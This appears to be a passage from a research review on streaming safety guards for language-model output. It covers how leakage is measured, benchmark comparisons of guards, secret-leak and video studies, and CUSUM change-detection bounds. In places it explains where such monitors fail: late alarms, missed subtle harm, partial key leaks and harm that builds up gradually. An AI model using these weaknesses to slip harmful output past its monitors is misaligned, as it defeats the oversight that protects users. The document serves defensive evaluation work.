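A case study by Wei and colleagues shows that a token count is a poor measure of harm. A user asks for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight. Without a guard, the model writes a 236-token answer containing ten suggested taunts, labelled humorous and light-hearted, and a closing reassurance. The guard's risk score rises as the suggestions accumulate and first exceeds the threshold of 0.5 at token 105. Because the guard checks each token before release, the reader receives 104 tokens, or 44 per cent of the answer, including four of the ten suggestions.

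Wei and colleagues chose this example to illustrate success, and they state that the guard cut the harmful text short but did not prevent exposure. Nobody marked where the harmful text began, so 104 is the number of tokens released, not the leakage. To calculate the leakage, we would have to subtract the tokens in any harmless introduction before the first taunt.

Whether the guard succeeded depends on what the user wanted. Each taunt works on its own, so a user who needs one insult now has four to choose from, and blocking the other six makes little difference. If the ten items were steps in a procedure and the same 104 tokens got out, the first four steps might be useless without the rest, or they might include the only one that is hard to find elsewhere.

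Tokens also differ in how much they convey. A hundred tokens of warnings and encouragement may give an attacker nothing useful, while five can be enough to reveal a door code. In the earlier example of a stalker who asks whether a woman lives at number 12, the single token "Yes" is enough to cause the harm. A guard with a mean leakage of ten tokens could therefore be very good at stopping long instructions but useless for questions like this.

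### Counting useful facts

A tester can measure content more directly by listing the useful facts in the full answer and giving each a weight. Let w be the weight of a fact, and count the fact as leaked if the reader has received all the text needed to learn it. Then

content-weighted leakage = sum of w over leaked facts ÷ sum of w over all facts in the answer.

With equal weights, the answer with the taunts has a content-weighted leakage of 0.4. The answer about the spare key names two hiding places, the mat at word 24 and the meter box at words 29 and 30. If the stream stops at word 26, six of the ten harmful words and one of the two facts have leaked. If it stops at word 29, nine words have leaked but only one fact by a strict count, although most readers could guess what follows "inside the meter". The list of facts, called a rubric, therefore needs a rule for partial facts.

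*PerceptFence* (2026) uses a similar count for AI assistants that can see a user's shared screen. Its sensitive exposure rate is the share of annotated sensitive items that appear where they must not, such as in the assistant's output, with every item weighted equally. The rate fell from 1 to 0 with the safeguard on. This is weak evidence, because the test had only 11 synthetic cases and its software counted only exact, case-sensitive matches. Exact matching might work for an account number, but it would miss most leaked instructions because a model can phrase them in many ways.

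When the leaked text gives instructions, someone has to read and judge it. Sharma and colleagues did this coarsely by asking whether attackers had obtained at least half the technical detail of an unguarded answer. A rubric that lists separate facts is more precise but takes more work. At ten minutes per answer, one person would need about 135 hours to score the 813 answers in Qwen3GuardTest, and a second person would have to rescore some of them to show how closely the two agree. A language model could do the scoring with less human work, but its mistakes would affect the results.

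For dangerous subjects such as weapons, only experts can judge which details of a procedure matter. Their rubric would list those details, so they could not publish it for others to check. The experts would also have to decide how much weight to give a fact that anyone can find with a web search.

Adding up weights fails when facts are harmful only in combination, as in the earlier example of the woman's employer, her station and the time she leaves work. The rubric would have to assign weights to combinations, and their number grows quickly with the number of facts. Adding up weights makes little sense for abuse or graphic text, where the share of answers with zero leakage is the better measure.

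### A minimal reporting standard

A tester should state the rule for labelling onsets, the tokenizer, how often the guard runs and the maximum answer length. The main result should be the mean leakage over all harmful answers, with every miss counted at its full harmful length. The tester should also report the miss rate, the mean over caught answers and a high percentile such as the 90th, so that readers can tell a guard that is always slightly late from one that is usually fast but sometimes fails completely. Premature alarms need a separate figure, because otherwise they look like perfect catches.

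All these figures should come from a single threshold. The tester should also report the false-alarm rate at that threshold, measured on harmless answers that were not used to set it. Some of those answers should deal with sensitive subjects, where false alarms are most likely. If the test replayed stored answers, the tester should say so and give the assumed values of c and B. For a live product, the tester can measure c by triggering an alarm at a known token and counting what still reaches the screen.

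When the harm comes from useful information, experts should also score a sample of the leaked text against a rubric. The sample should include some of the shortest leaks, since these look harmless in a token count.

Testers could also publish four numbers for every harmful answer: its length, the onset of harm, the position of the first alarm and the position of the last token released. These numbers contain no harmful text, so testers could release them even for dangerous subjects, and other researchers could use them to calculate leakage, delay and misses without repeating the test.

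## How much leaks in published tests, and why it differs between tasks

Papers seldom report mean leakage directly, so readers have to work it out from detection rates and delays. For text, Zibakhsh and colleagues provide the fullest set of these figures, comparing three guards on the 813 harmful answers in Qwen3GuardTest.

### Three guards on the same 813 answers

The chatbot in this test is Qwen3-0.6B, far smaller than the models behind commercial products. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate guard model of the same size. SingProbe is a probe on three of the chatbot's layers. ToRA, from Zibakhsh and colleagues, is a compromise between the two. It runs a second path through the upper half of the chatbot's layers, adds about 2.4 million parameters, and produces a safety score at every token.

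The table gives the results with false alarms limited to 5 per cent and to 1 per cent. The numbers of missed answers are calculated from the published detection rates.

| | ToRA | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 per cent budget** | | | |
| Caught | 83.6% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
| Median delay | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 7 tokens |
| First alarm inside the labelled sentence | 75.6% | 77.1% | 61.5% |
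| Missed answers | about 133 | about 124 | about 229 |
| **1 per cent budget** | | | |
| Caught | 59.5% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Median delay | 8.3 tokens | 17 tokens | 12 tokens |
| First alarm inside the labelled sentence | 50.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |
| Missed answers | about 329 | about 317 | about 419 |

A median delay of five to seven tokens is shorter than most sentences, and some of those tokens may be harmless, because a labelled sentence often opens with neutral words. But these medians almost certainly exclude cases that were never detected, because SingProbe's detection rate is low at the stricter budget.

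Zibakhsh and colleagues do not give the length of the harmful parts, so the total leakage from missed answers is unknown. If each missed answer had 200 harmful tokens, ToRA's misses alone would add about 33 tokens to its mean leakage at the 5 per cent budget and 81 at the 1 per cent budget. The difference between a median delay of 5 tokens and one of 8 is small by comparison.

The stricter budget also produces more late alarms. At 1 per cent, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 61.0 per cent of the answers, but its first alarm came inside the labelled sentence in only 43.3 per cent and before or after it in the other 17.7 per cent. The labelled sentence opens the answer in 91 per cent of cases, so the alarm can come before it in at most 9 per cent. The guard must therefore have fired after the harmful sentence was complete in at least about 9 per cent of all the answers.

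ToRA's lead over SingProbe may be smaller than it appears in the table. The thresholds give the detectors the same false-alarm rate on the harmless answers used to set them, but the rates differ on other text. At the 5 per cent setting, ToRA flagged 8.3 per cent of harmless answers from BeaverTails, Qwen3Guard-Stream 8.6 per cent and SingProbe 4.8 per cent. Linear interpolation between ToRA's two settings gives a detection rate of about 71 per cent when it flags 4.8 per cent of those answers, almost the same as SingProbe's 71.8 per cent. ToRA's true detection rate at that point is probably somewhat higher, but probably not by enough to keep its 12-point lead.

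ToRA leads Qwen3Guard-Stream by two tokens at the looser budget partly because it fires after one unsafe token, while Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two in a row.

Results also depend on the labels, and each guard may do best where these resemble the ones it was trained on. Zibakhsh and colleagues used Qwen3Guard-Stream to find the onsets in ToRA's training data, and the test set comes from the makers of that guard. On SingStreamBench, a set of 210 answers, SingProbe separated harmful from harmless answers better than both competitors, but the language model that marked the onsets there had also marked SingProbe's training data.

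### The same answers, timed by the sentence

Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 answers to test StreamGuard, their guard that predicts how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. The 8-billion-parameter version flagged 92.6 per cent of the answers (about 753) by the end of the labelled sentence, flagged 2.5 per cent (about 20) later and missed 4.9 per cent (about 40). Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size flagged 89.9 per cent by the end of the labelled sentence, flagged 2.2 per cent later and missed 7.9 per cent.

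Even under a rule that tests timing, all nine guards in the main comparison never fired on more answers than they flagged late, by ratios from 1.7 to 9. Larger guards did not always miss less. In strict mode, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 9.6 per cent, the middle one 6.3 per cent and the largest 7.9 per cent.

Zibakhsh and colleagues also tested the smallest model, which missed 15.3 per cent of the same answers at one false-alarm budget and 39.0 per cent at the other. Their results very likely differ from those of Kavumba and colleagues because of the threshold. Kavumba and colleagues used the guard's published rule without fixing a false-alarm budget, and that rule probably flags more than 5 per cent of the harmless answers that Zibakhsh and colleagues used for calibration. Kavumba and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 7.1 per cent for this guard on the harmless part of XSTest,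 whose answers share much of their wording with harmful requests.

The training labels also affect how early alarms come. StreamGuard normally learns from the average harmfulness of 16 continuations per prefix. When Kavumba and colleagues used the most harmful continuation instead, alarms came late on 1.2 per cent of the harmful answers, but false alarms on XSTest rose from 4.5 to 6.8 per cent. With the least harmful continuation, alarms came late on 9.0 per cent of the harmful answers, and false alarms fell to 4.1 per cent.

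### Tests that count from the start of the answer

*SentGuard* tests a guard with 4 billion parameters that checks an answer after every sentence or clause. On average over five test sets, it caught 90.5 per cent of harmful answers within the first two sentences or clauses and raised false alarms on 7.4 per cent of harmless answers. Results differed widely between the test sets. In the table, the numbers of tokens read are estimated from the tokens saved and the share of the answer read, and the false-alarm rate for StreamSafe is calculated from the published average.

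| Test set | Caught in first sentence | Caught within two | False alarms | Tokens saved | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 7.9% | 64 | about 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 15.2% | 90 | about 21 |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 253 | about 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 4.5% | 451 | about 22 |
| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 89.8% | 4.8% | 164 | about 16 |

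The competing guards ran at their own settings, so in most of the comparisons a guard may catch harm sooner only because it flags text more readily. The comparison on WildGuardTest is fairer because the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream had a false-alarm rate of 4.0 per cent, close to SentGuard's 4.5 per cent. It caught only 52.8 per cent of harmful answers within two sentences. GPT-5.5, a general model with no special training for the task, did not close the gap with SentGuard. It caught 39.4 per cent within two sentences and had a false-alarm rate of 16.3 per cent.

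SentGuard catches 96.4 per cent of the harmful Safe-RLHF answers in the first sentence, but these detections may depend largely on the user's request, since the pieces average about ten tokens and SentGuard also takes the request as input. It flags 15.2 per cent of the harmless answers in the same set, which would fit that explanation, although difficult or disputed answers could produce the same rate.

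In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li and colleagues report that their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, stops harmful answers after processing 18 per cent of the text on average. It stops about half of them within the first 10 per cent of their tokens and over 80 per cent within the first 30 per cent. The largest version missed 2.8 per cent of harmful answers and flagged 2.3 per cent of harmless ones.

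The harmful answers in their dataset average about 416 words, so 18 per cent is roughly 75 words. We don't know how many of those were harmful, because Li and colleagues count from the start of the answer rather than from the onset of harm. As a rough estimate, 25 of the 75 would be labelled harmful, since about a third of the words in harmful answers are, and these words are spread fairly evenly. But the labelling method marks every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence, so many of these words are harmless by themselves.

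Li and colleagues found that raising the monitor's limit from one harmful token to ten reduced the share of harmful answers it caught from about 99 to 91 per cent, but increased the share of its alarms that were correct from about 84 to 98 per cent.

The tests by Zibakhsh, Li and the SentGuard team all point to the value of training guards on unfinished answers. Without this training, ToRA caught only 19.9 per cent of harmful answers at the 5 per cent budget, although it judged complete answers about as well as it did with the training. SentGuard caught 53.9 per cent of the WildGuardTest answers in the first sentence without it, compared with 83.5 per cent with it. A 7-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues had trained on complete answers flagged 37 per cent of the harmless answers when they ran it on growing prefixes. Scores on complete text are therefore a poor guide to how much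 a guard will let through.

### Figures that do not belong side by side

The four sets of results start the clock at different points and allow different numbers of false alarms.

| Test | Where the count starts | False-alarm control | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zibakhsh and colleagues | Start of the labelled sentence | Same budget for all guards | Tokens |
| Kavumba and colleagues | End of the labelled sentence | None in the timing test | On time, late or missed |
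| *SentGuard* | Start of the answer | None, rates reported | Sentences or clauses |
| Li and colleagues | Start of the answer | Chosen to balance both errors | Share of the answer |

StreamGuard's 92.6 per cent on-time rate and ToRA's 83.6 per cent detection rate do not show which guard is better, even though they come from the same answers, because only ToRA was held to a limit on false alarms. SentGuard's average of 1.72 sentences and the Streaming Content Monitor's 18 per cent cannot be converted into delays, because that would require subtracting the point where the harm began, which is not available for either figure. Comparisons within each paper are safer, especially where the false-alarm rates are close.

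Only one of the tests counts tokens from the point where harm begins, and in that test harm nearly always begins in the first sentence. Its median delay of 5 to 7 tokens may not hold for answers that turn harmful on the second page.

### Harm in a few tokens

A product that shows text immediately and has a detection delay of five tokens leaks at least six harmful tokens. That is enough for a slur, a house number and street, or a four-digit code. In a harmful procedure of 200 tokens, six tokens are 3 per cent of the text and often not useful by themselves. Zibakhsh and colleagues pool all kinds of harm in one median, so an operator worried about slurs and one worried about weapons would read the same figure.

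*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested how often passwords and access keys leak from a software assistant made of four language-model agents that pass their work along. One agent may open a configuration file containing a secret key, and a later one may copy the key into code or a log that the user receives. Without a safeguard, at least one secret leaked in 71.2 per cent of 2,000 tasks. Pressure in the prompt, such as urgency or a claim of authority, made little difference, with a rate of 70.4 per cent under low pressure and 73.5 per cent under high pressure.

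The PRISM safeguard computes a risk score at each token from 16 signals. Some come from the text, such as a string that looks like a key, and others from the model's probabilities. A model writing an ordinary sentence has many plausible next words, but once it starts copying a stored key, nearly all the probability falls on a single token. PRISM removes the suspicious text if the score is moderate and stops generation if it is high. It let no complete secret through in the benchmark. The best competing method, which labels suspicious spans in finished text, let secrets through in 15.0 per cent of tasks.

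The zero result depends on a definition of leakage that suits secrets. Tapwal and colleagues count a leak only if the final output contains the whole secret, so they would count none if 16 characters of a 20-character key got out. If each character is a letter or digit, an attacker would then have 62⁴, or about 14.8 million, possibilities left, which a computer can go through quickly if it can test guesses offline.

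PRISM also has an advantage over safeguards against abuse or dangerous instructions. Its operator registers the secrets in advance, and after generation a second check compares every eight-character piece of the output with hashed pieces of those secrets. This check may explain part of the result, because the system's reported recall is only 71.2 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with zero leakage unless something else catches the rest.

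Still, a guard has more time to stop a long key than a slur, because a key often takes a dozen or more tokens to write and the early ones are useless without the later ones. Personal details are more like slurs. A diagnosis can be a single word that looks like any other, and no operator can register every fact that would hurt someone. The PRISM benchmark covers only credentials, so its results are weak evidence about leaks of personal details.

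### Harm that builds up

The clearest comparison between kinds of harm comes from video. Cao and colleagues generated clips of 81 frames, about five seconds each, in seven chunks. Without a safeguard, unsafe clips averaged 46.25 harmful frames. When their guard halted streams by itself, the average fell to 6.61 frames, or about 0.4 seconds of video.

That guard left 71.1 per cent of the unsafe streams with no exposure, but some of those would have shown no harm anyway. It prevented all exposure in about 63 per cent of the streams that would otherwise have shown harm. The streams that still showed harm showed about 23 harmful frames each, or 1.4 seconds. This is well above the overall average, which includes the streams with no exposure.

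Cao and colleagues then used the guard only to decide which chunks a slower video model should examine before release. This reduced the average to 2.35 frames. Examining every chunk with the video model left 0.91 frames but required about 15 times as much checking on harmless streams. Broken down by kind of harm, the combined system leaves the following:

| Kind of harm | Start | Harmful frames, no safeguard | Harmful frames, combined system | Share still shown |
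|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | Immediate | 68.77 | 0.32 | 0.5% |
| Pornography | Late | 60.12 | 1.71 | 2.8% |
| Violence | Immediate | 54.61 | 1.04 | 1.9% |
| Violence | Late | 40.11 | 3.71 | 9.2% |
| Disturbing images | Immediate | 59.13 | 4.39 | 7.4% |
| Disturbing images | Late | 39.37 | 2.34 | 5.9% |
| Harmful sequence of actions | Immediate | 15.69 | 3.89 | 24.8% |
| Harmful sequence of actions | Late | 12.29 | 2.68 | 21.8% |

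In the last category, each frame can look harmless on its own, such as a hand near a stove or a figure beside a railing, but the order of events makes the scene dangerous. The system still showed more than a fifth of the harmful frames in this category, compared with less than 3 per cent of the pornographic ones. In absolute terms the difference is only a few frames, because harmful sequences contain fewer harmful frames.

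The result also depends on how much checking the operator allows. When Cao and colleagues let the video model examine an average of 20 frames per harmless stream instead of 5, exposure to harmful sequences fell from 3.27 to 0.82 frames, slightly below the figure for harm visible in a single frame. The slower video model can therefore recognise these sequences, but the faster guard often does not trigger it early enough.

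The labels in this study come mainly from software, including the same video model that does the checking, so they could favour the combined system. Cao and colleagues therefore had 50 people judge a sample. On the 70 complete streams in that sample, the system reduced the average from 48.6 to 3.1 frames.

Evidence of harm accumulates through a written procedure as it does through a harmful video sequence, but the similarity is limited. A single written step can name the one ingredient that reveals the whole answer, and a guard may recognise a procedure's purpose from its title. The four text tests have no comparable breakdown, so the claim that procedures take longer to detect than abuse is plausible for text but rests mainly on video evidence.

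### Where the harm starts

SentGuard caught 96.4 per cent of harmful Safe-RLHF answers in the first sentence, but only 54.6 per cent of harmful StreamSafe answers, rising to 89.8 per cent by the second sentence. All seven competing systems also caught a smaller share of StreamSafe answers in the first sentence. StreamSafe includes the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, and the risk in that reasoning often emerges gradually. If the harm in many of these answers begins in the second sentence, the later alarms were on time and no extra harmful text escaped. The published results don't show whether this happened because they don't measure delay from the point where the harm begins.

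Harm that starts late in an answer can make the leak smaller or larger. The largest possible leak is smaller because less harmful text remains if the guard misses it. But the guard must first get through a longer harmless part without triggering, and cues from that part may cause it to misjudge what follows. In the video test, an image classifier that examined 16 frames per second let through 4.82 harmful frames of pornography when it appeared immediately and 27.96 when it followed an ordinary scene. With violence, the same classifier did better on late starts, letting through 2.36 frames compared with 8.36. Each group has only 56 streams, but noise alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

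More harmful frames got through when Cao and colleagues replaced a harmless request with a harmful one partway through the video. Viewers saw an average of 10.93 harmful frames without a safeguard, 6.63 with the combined system, and 1.48 when the video model ran on every chunk. The lightweight guard reads the generator's internal state, which still contains traces of the harmless opening after the picture has changed.

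The wording of an answer sometimes signals that it is about to turn harmful. Li and colleagues describe an answer about poaching that first calls it illegal and harmful to local communities, then continues with "However" and a guide for people who want to do it anyway. Their monitor often gives weight to such conjunctions before it stops an answer. There is less warning when an answer moves from background to instructions without one.

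### How long the answer is

SentGuard read roughly the same number of tokens on every test set before it fired, although the harmful answers ranged from about 87 tokens on BeaverTails to about 473 on WildGuardTest.

Answer length therefore affects how much text a guard prevents by stopping an answer more than it affects how quickly the guard stops it. Longer answers also leak more text when the guard misses them. If a guard missed 5 per cent of the harmful answers in each set, and these were harmful throughout, the misses would add about 4 tokens to mean leakage on BeaverTails and 24 on WildGuardTest. A guard with the same speed and accuracy on both sets would look several times worse on WildGuardTest.

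Longer videos follow a similar pattern. When Cao and colleagues made the clips about three times as long, exposure rose from 46.25 to 134.01 frames without a safeguard, but only from 6.61 to 10.81 with a guard that halts streams by itself. The caught streams leak about as much as before, so most of the increase presumably comes from streams on which the guard fires late or never.

The miss rate therefore matters more than the delay for a chatbot that writes pages of text. When a service limits answers to a few sentences, a miss leaks less text, and a ten-token delay lets through a larger share of the text that could leak.

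### Harm that no single phrase reveals

A polite reply may encourage someone to stop taking medicine or to hide an injury without using any words that a filter would flag. *AERIC* (2026) tests a probe on such cases, using a set of 1,094 dialogue replies called DiaSafety and 550 examples of good and bad personal advice.

AERIC's score has three parts. The first estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. The second checks for signs that the answer is supportive or sets limits, which count against an alarm. The third compares the answer with safe and unsafe answers to similar requests. AERIC then smooths the score with a running average, giving 30 per cent of the weight to the newest token and 70 per cent to the previous average. This prevents one odd token from stopping an answer, but it also delays the alarm. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average takes two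 tokens to pass 0.5 and seven to pass 0.9.

The main results measure the probability that a guard scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect guard 1. With Qwen3-8B as the chatbot, AERIC reached 0.71 on DiaSafety and 0.86 on the advice set. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream reached 0.68 and 0.82.

Guards with these scores would miss many harmful answers. If the scores of harmful and harmless answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a guard allowed to flag 5 per cent of harmless answers would catch only about 20 per cent of harmful ones at a value of 0.71, and about 45 per cent at 0.86. Real scores will not follow the curves exactly, but both figures are far below the 84 per cent that ToRA caught on Qwen3GuardTest. *AERIC* takes the score at the end of the answer, when the guard has the whole text to judge, so waiting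 longer would not reduce the misses.

The hard part seems to be telling harmful advice from firm but acceptable advice. With only the part that predicts harm, AERIC scored 0.69 on the advice set. Adding the part that recognises supportive answers raised this to 0.84.

*AERIC* also reports early alarms, but on direct harmful requests rather than subtle ones. With Qwen3-8B, it fired within 64 tokens on 64.4 per cent of 320 requests from the HarmBench test set, compared with 10.6 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The comparison is uneven because only AERIC had a threshold chosen to allow up to 10 per cent false alarms. The test labels requests rather than answers, so an alarm on a refusal counts the same as one on real help. Nearly nine in ten of AERIC's alarms came within the first eight tokens, which suggests it was responding largely to the request.

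There is little evidence beyond single cases on how quickly guards catch subtle harm. In the earlier example from Wei and colleagues, a guard took 105 tokens to stop a list of ten taunts that the model presented as light-hearted. By then, four of the taunts had appeared.

In a larger test, on video, Cao and colleagues wrote 509 requests that never name anything harmful, such as one for a butcher's shop in summer after three days without power. The combined system reduced exposure from 7.91 to 3.26 frames, which left 41 per cent of the exposure, compared with 5 per cent in the main test. Some of the gap comes from unfamiliar material, since retraining the guard on part of this set cut exposure on the rest by just under a third.

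### Other languages

Language probably affects leakage, but evidence is missing. *AERIC* lists languages among the conditions it did not test, and Zibakhsh and Kavumba each report one combined result for all 813 answers. A guard can perform worse in a language with few training examples, and such languages also have fewer onset labels. Lenin and colleagues had no onset labels for the multilingual version of their guard.

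Measuring leaks in tokens also makes it hard to compare languages. Tokenizers often break words from less common languages into more pieces, and a single character can take more than one token. Ten tokens might contain seven or eight words of English but only three or four of another language. A guard with the same delay in tokens would leak less meaning in the second language, even if it were no better at recognising harm. Anyone comparing languages would need to report characters or useful facts alongside tokens.

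### Matching the measure to the harm

An operator can choose the relevant published figures by the kind of harm. The table assumes a leak of about six tokens for text, based on the best median delays above.

| Kind of harm | What a short leak contains | Measure that suits |
|---|---|---|
| Slur or insult | Often all of it | Share of harmful answers with zero leakage |
| Private fact, such as a diagnosis or address | Often all of it | Share of answers in which the fact gets out |
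| Password or access key | A fragment, useless unless the rest is easy to guess | Share of answers that release the whole secret or enough to guess it |
| List of separate items, such as taunts | The first item or part of it | Number of complete items released |
| Dangerous procedure | Usually an introduction or part of a step | Content-weighted leakage, with every miss counted in full |
| Subtly harmful advice | Often nothing recognisable yet | Miss rate at a fixed false-alarm budget, then delay from onsets marked by people |
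| Facts harmful only in combination | One fact, harmless alone | Share of answers that release the harmful combination |
| Graphic video | Less than a second of images | Share of streams with no harmful frames, and mean frames in the others |

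## Detection delay against false alarms

If a safeguard waits for stronger evidence before stopping the model, it interrupts fewer harmless answers but lets more harmful tokens through. A branch of statistics called quickest change detection studies this tradeoff by examining how soon an observer can detect a change in a stream of data while keeping false alarms rare. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) traces the subject to quality control in the 1920s and 1930s.

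### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a guard gives every token a high or low score. In harmless text, 10 per cent of tokens get a high score, and in harmful text 50 per cent do. A high score is five times as likely in harmful text as in harmless text, and a low score is 0.56 times as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios, +1.61 and −0.59, measure how far each score shifts the evidence towards or away from harm.

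In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a rule for adding up such evidence, known as CUSUM (short for cumulative sum). Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, give a version that needs only one stored number:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. Add the evidence from each new token.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
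4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold b.

In symbols, with W for the total after token n,

W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + log(f₁ ÷ f₀)),

where f₁ and f₀ are the probabilities of the token's score in harmful and in harmless text.

In the example, the total tends to fall by 0.37 per token in harmless text, so it keeps returning to zero. After the onset, it tends to rise by 0.51 per token. Without the reset in step 3, a harmless opening of 200 tokens would lower the total to about −74, and it would take roughly 144 harmful tokens to get back to zero.

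Suppose the first ten harmful tokens score high, low, high, high, low, high, high, low, high, high. The running total is then 1.61, 1.02, 2.63, 4.24, 3.65, 5.26, 6.87, 6.28, 7.89 and 9.50. The alarm comes at the ninth token with a threshold of 6.91 and at the tenth with a threshold of 9.21. Seven high scores in ten is lucky, and the total climbs more slowly with the usual five.

Xie and colleagues show the same trade-off on simulated data. The average shifts from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, a change too small to see in a plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect it much faster but would raise a false alarm at observation 112.

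### A floor on the delay

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that no rule can escape this trade. His bound uses two quantities. The first, g, is the mean number of harmless tokens between false alarms. The second, D, is the average evidence that one harmful token provides, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. In the example, D is half of 1.61 minus half of 0.59, or 0.51 nats. When g is large, the average delay in the worst case is at least about

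log(g) ÷ D.

About once in g tokens, harmless text happens to produce a run of scores that looks g times as likely to come from harmful text. That ratio equals log(g) nats of evidence, so a guard that waits for log(g) nats rarely raises a false alarm. Each harmful token supplies D nats on average, so the guard needs about log(g) ÷ D of them, and the delay grows with the logarithm of g.

CUSUM reaches this floor in the limit of very rare false alarms. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a model's reasoning has settled on an answer. It gives a guarantee that a threshold of log(g) keeps the average gap between false alarms at g or more.

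With D = 0.5 and one false alarm in 10,000 tokens, the floor is 9.21 ÷ 0.5, or about 18 tokens. With one false alarm in 1,000 tokens, it is about 14. The table gives the floor for other values.

| Evidence per harmful token | g = 100 | g = 1,000 | g = 10,000 | g = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 46 | 69 | 92 | 115 |
| 0.5 nats | 9 | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| 1 nat | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| 3.5 nats | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

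Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds the same number of tokens to the delay, 4.6 when D, the evidence per token, is 0.5. Doubling D halves the delay. Lorden's definition counts an alarm at the first changed observation as a delay of one, so it corresponds to leakage in a product that shows every token immediately. Xie and colleagues count the same alarm as a delay of zero.

Moving the threshold only trades delay against false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both at once. Anthropic's successor to Constitutional Classifiers illustrates this, though with missed attacks rather than delay. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the older system's separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that judges the two together. Serious successful attacks fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, and refusals on live traffic fell from 0.073 to 0.038 per cent. The attack counts are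 small, and some of the gain may come from the new classifier's size, since it cost 50 per cent more to run.

### Where text breaks the assumptions

This form of the bound assumes that the scores are independent. In real text, ten high scores in one sentence may all result from the same alarming word, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent scores. Xie and colleagues describe an extension by the statistician Tze Leung Lai, which measures the evidence in each observation given all earlier observations. The bound has the same form, with the long-run average of this conditional evidence in place of D.

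The theory also assumes an abrupt and lasting change. An answer that drifts from background into instructions does not change abruptly, and its first harmful tokens may provide little evidence. Other answers end, or turn harmless again, before enough evidence has built up, so the guard misses the harmful part entirely rather than detecting it late. A harmful part of ten tokens supplies about five nats when D is 0.5, well short of the 9.21 that a CUSUM guard needs for g = 10,000. In the example with high and low scores, such a guard would catch only about 18 per cent of harmful parts this short.

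CUSUM requires specifying how scores behave in harmful text, but abuse, weapons instructions and private addresses produce different patterns. A guard can test many possible patterns at once or average over them. According to Xie and colleagues, these methods generally can't just update one stored number, as CUSUM does, so the guard has to go back over earlier tokens.

Lorden's version assumes the guard has no advance information about when the change will come, but a guard often has some because it can read the request. In a version that the mathematician Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s, every token has a known chance of being the onset, and the guard fires when the probability that the onset has passed is high enough. If each token has a 5 per cent chance of being the onset and D is 0.5, this information shortens the delay by only about 9 per cent. A guard can save more time by treating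 a suspicious request as strong evidence from the start, but it will then stop more refusals and harmless explanations.

The formula is also only an approximation for the values of g that chatbots need. When the predicted delay is two or three tokens, the terms it leaves out can be as large as the prediction. The formula also does not rule out alarms before the onset, which can occur if the harmless text before it already differs from the openings of ordinary answers.

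### A test on made-up statements

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the theory to language models, but to detect hallucinations (passages that a model makes up) rather than harmful text. Itkin tested the detectors on RAGTruth, a public collection of answers in which people have marked such passages. Of its 2,700 test answers, 943 contain at least one hallucination. The detectors receive 33 numbers per token, including text statistics, the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and scores for whether one text supports another.

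Itkin first checked whether hallucinations resemble the sudden, lasting changes that the theory assumes. The next token is hallucinated about 0.4 per cent of the time after a faithful token and 90.7 per cent of the time after a hallucinated one, so hallucinations start rarely but last about 11 tokens. The 33 numbers carry an estimated 3.5 nats of evidence per hallucinated token, which puts the floor on detection delay at about 1.3 tokens when one false alarm is allowed per 100 tokens. A second way of estimating the evidence gave 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens.

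The actual detectors were much slower. These are the results at one false alarm per 100 tokens:

| Detector | Mean delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, single threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

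A recurrent network carries a memory from one token to the next. Itkin describes the network as a learned CUSUM because it learns from examples how much evidence each token provides, instead of calculating this from known probabilities. A conventional CUSUM, which assumed that each of the 33 numbers follows its own bell curve, took about 41 tokens to raise an alarm.

The delays of 11 to 13 tokens understate how slow the detectors are, because they leave out the onsets that the detectors missed. Counting each missed onset at the largest possible delay raises the averages to between 56 and 66 tokens. Itkin writes that every detector caught under a third of the onsets, but the decision trees caught 40 per cent. Some onsets count as missed because the alarm came too early. This probably explains why the recurrent network with CUSUM caught more onsets (32 per cent) rather than fewer when the limit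 was tightened to one false alarm in 200 tokens. The average hallucination is no longer than the average delay, so many alarms probably came after the hallucination had ended.

The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is per token, which makes the results look worse still. The answers are about 120 tokens long, so if false alarms were independent, a detector with this rate would interrupt about 70 per cent of the answers without hallucinations. To interrupt only 1 per cent of them, it would have to limit false alarms to about one in 10,000 tokens, as Itkin points out. That would raise the theoretical minimum delay only from 1.3 to 2.6 tokens, but the real detectors would presumably miss more hallucinations.

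### Why the detectors were so far from the floor

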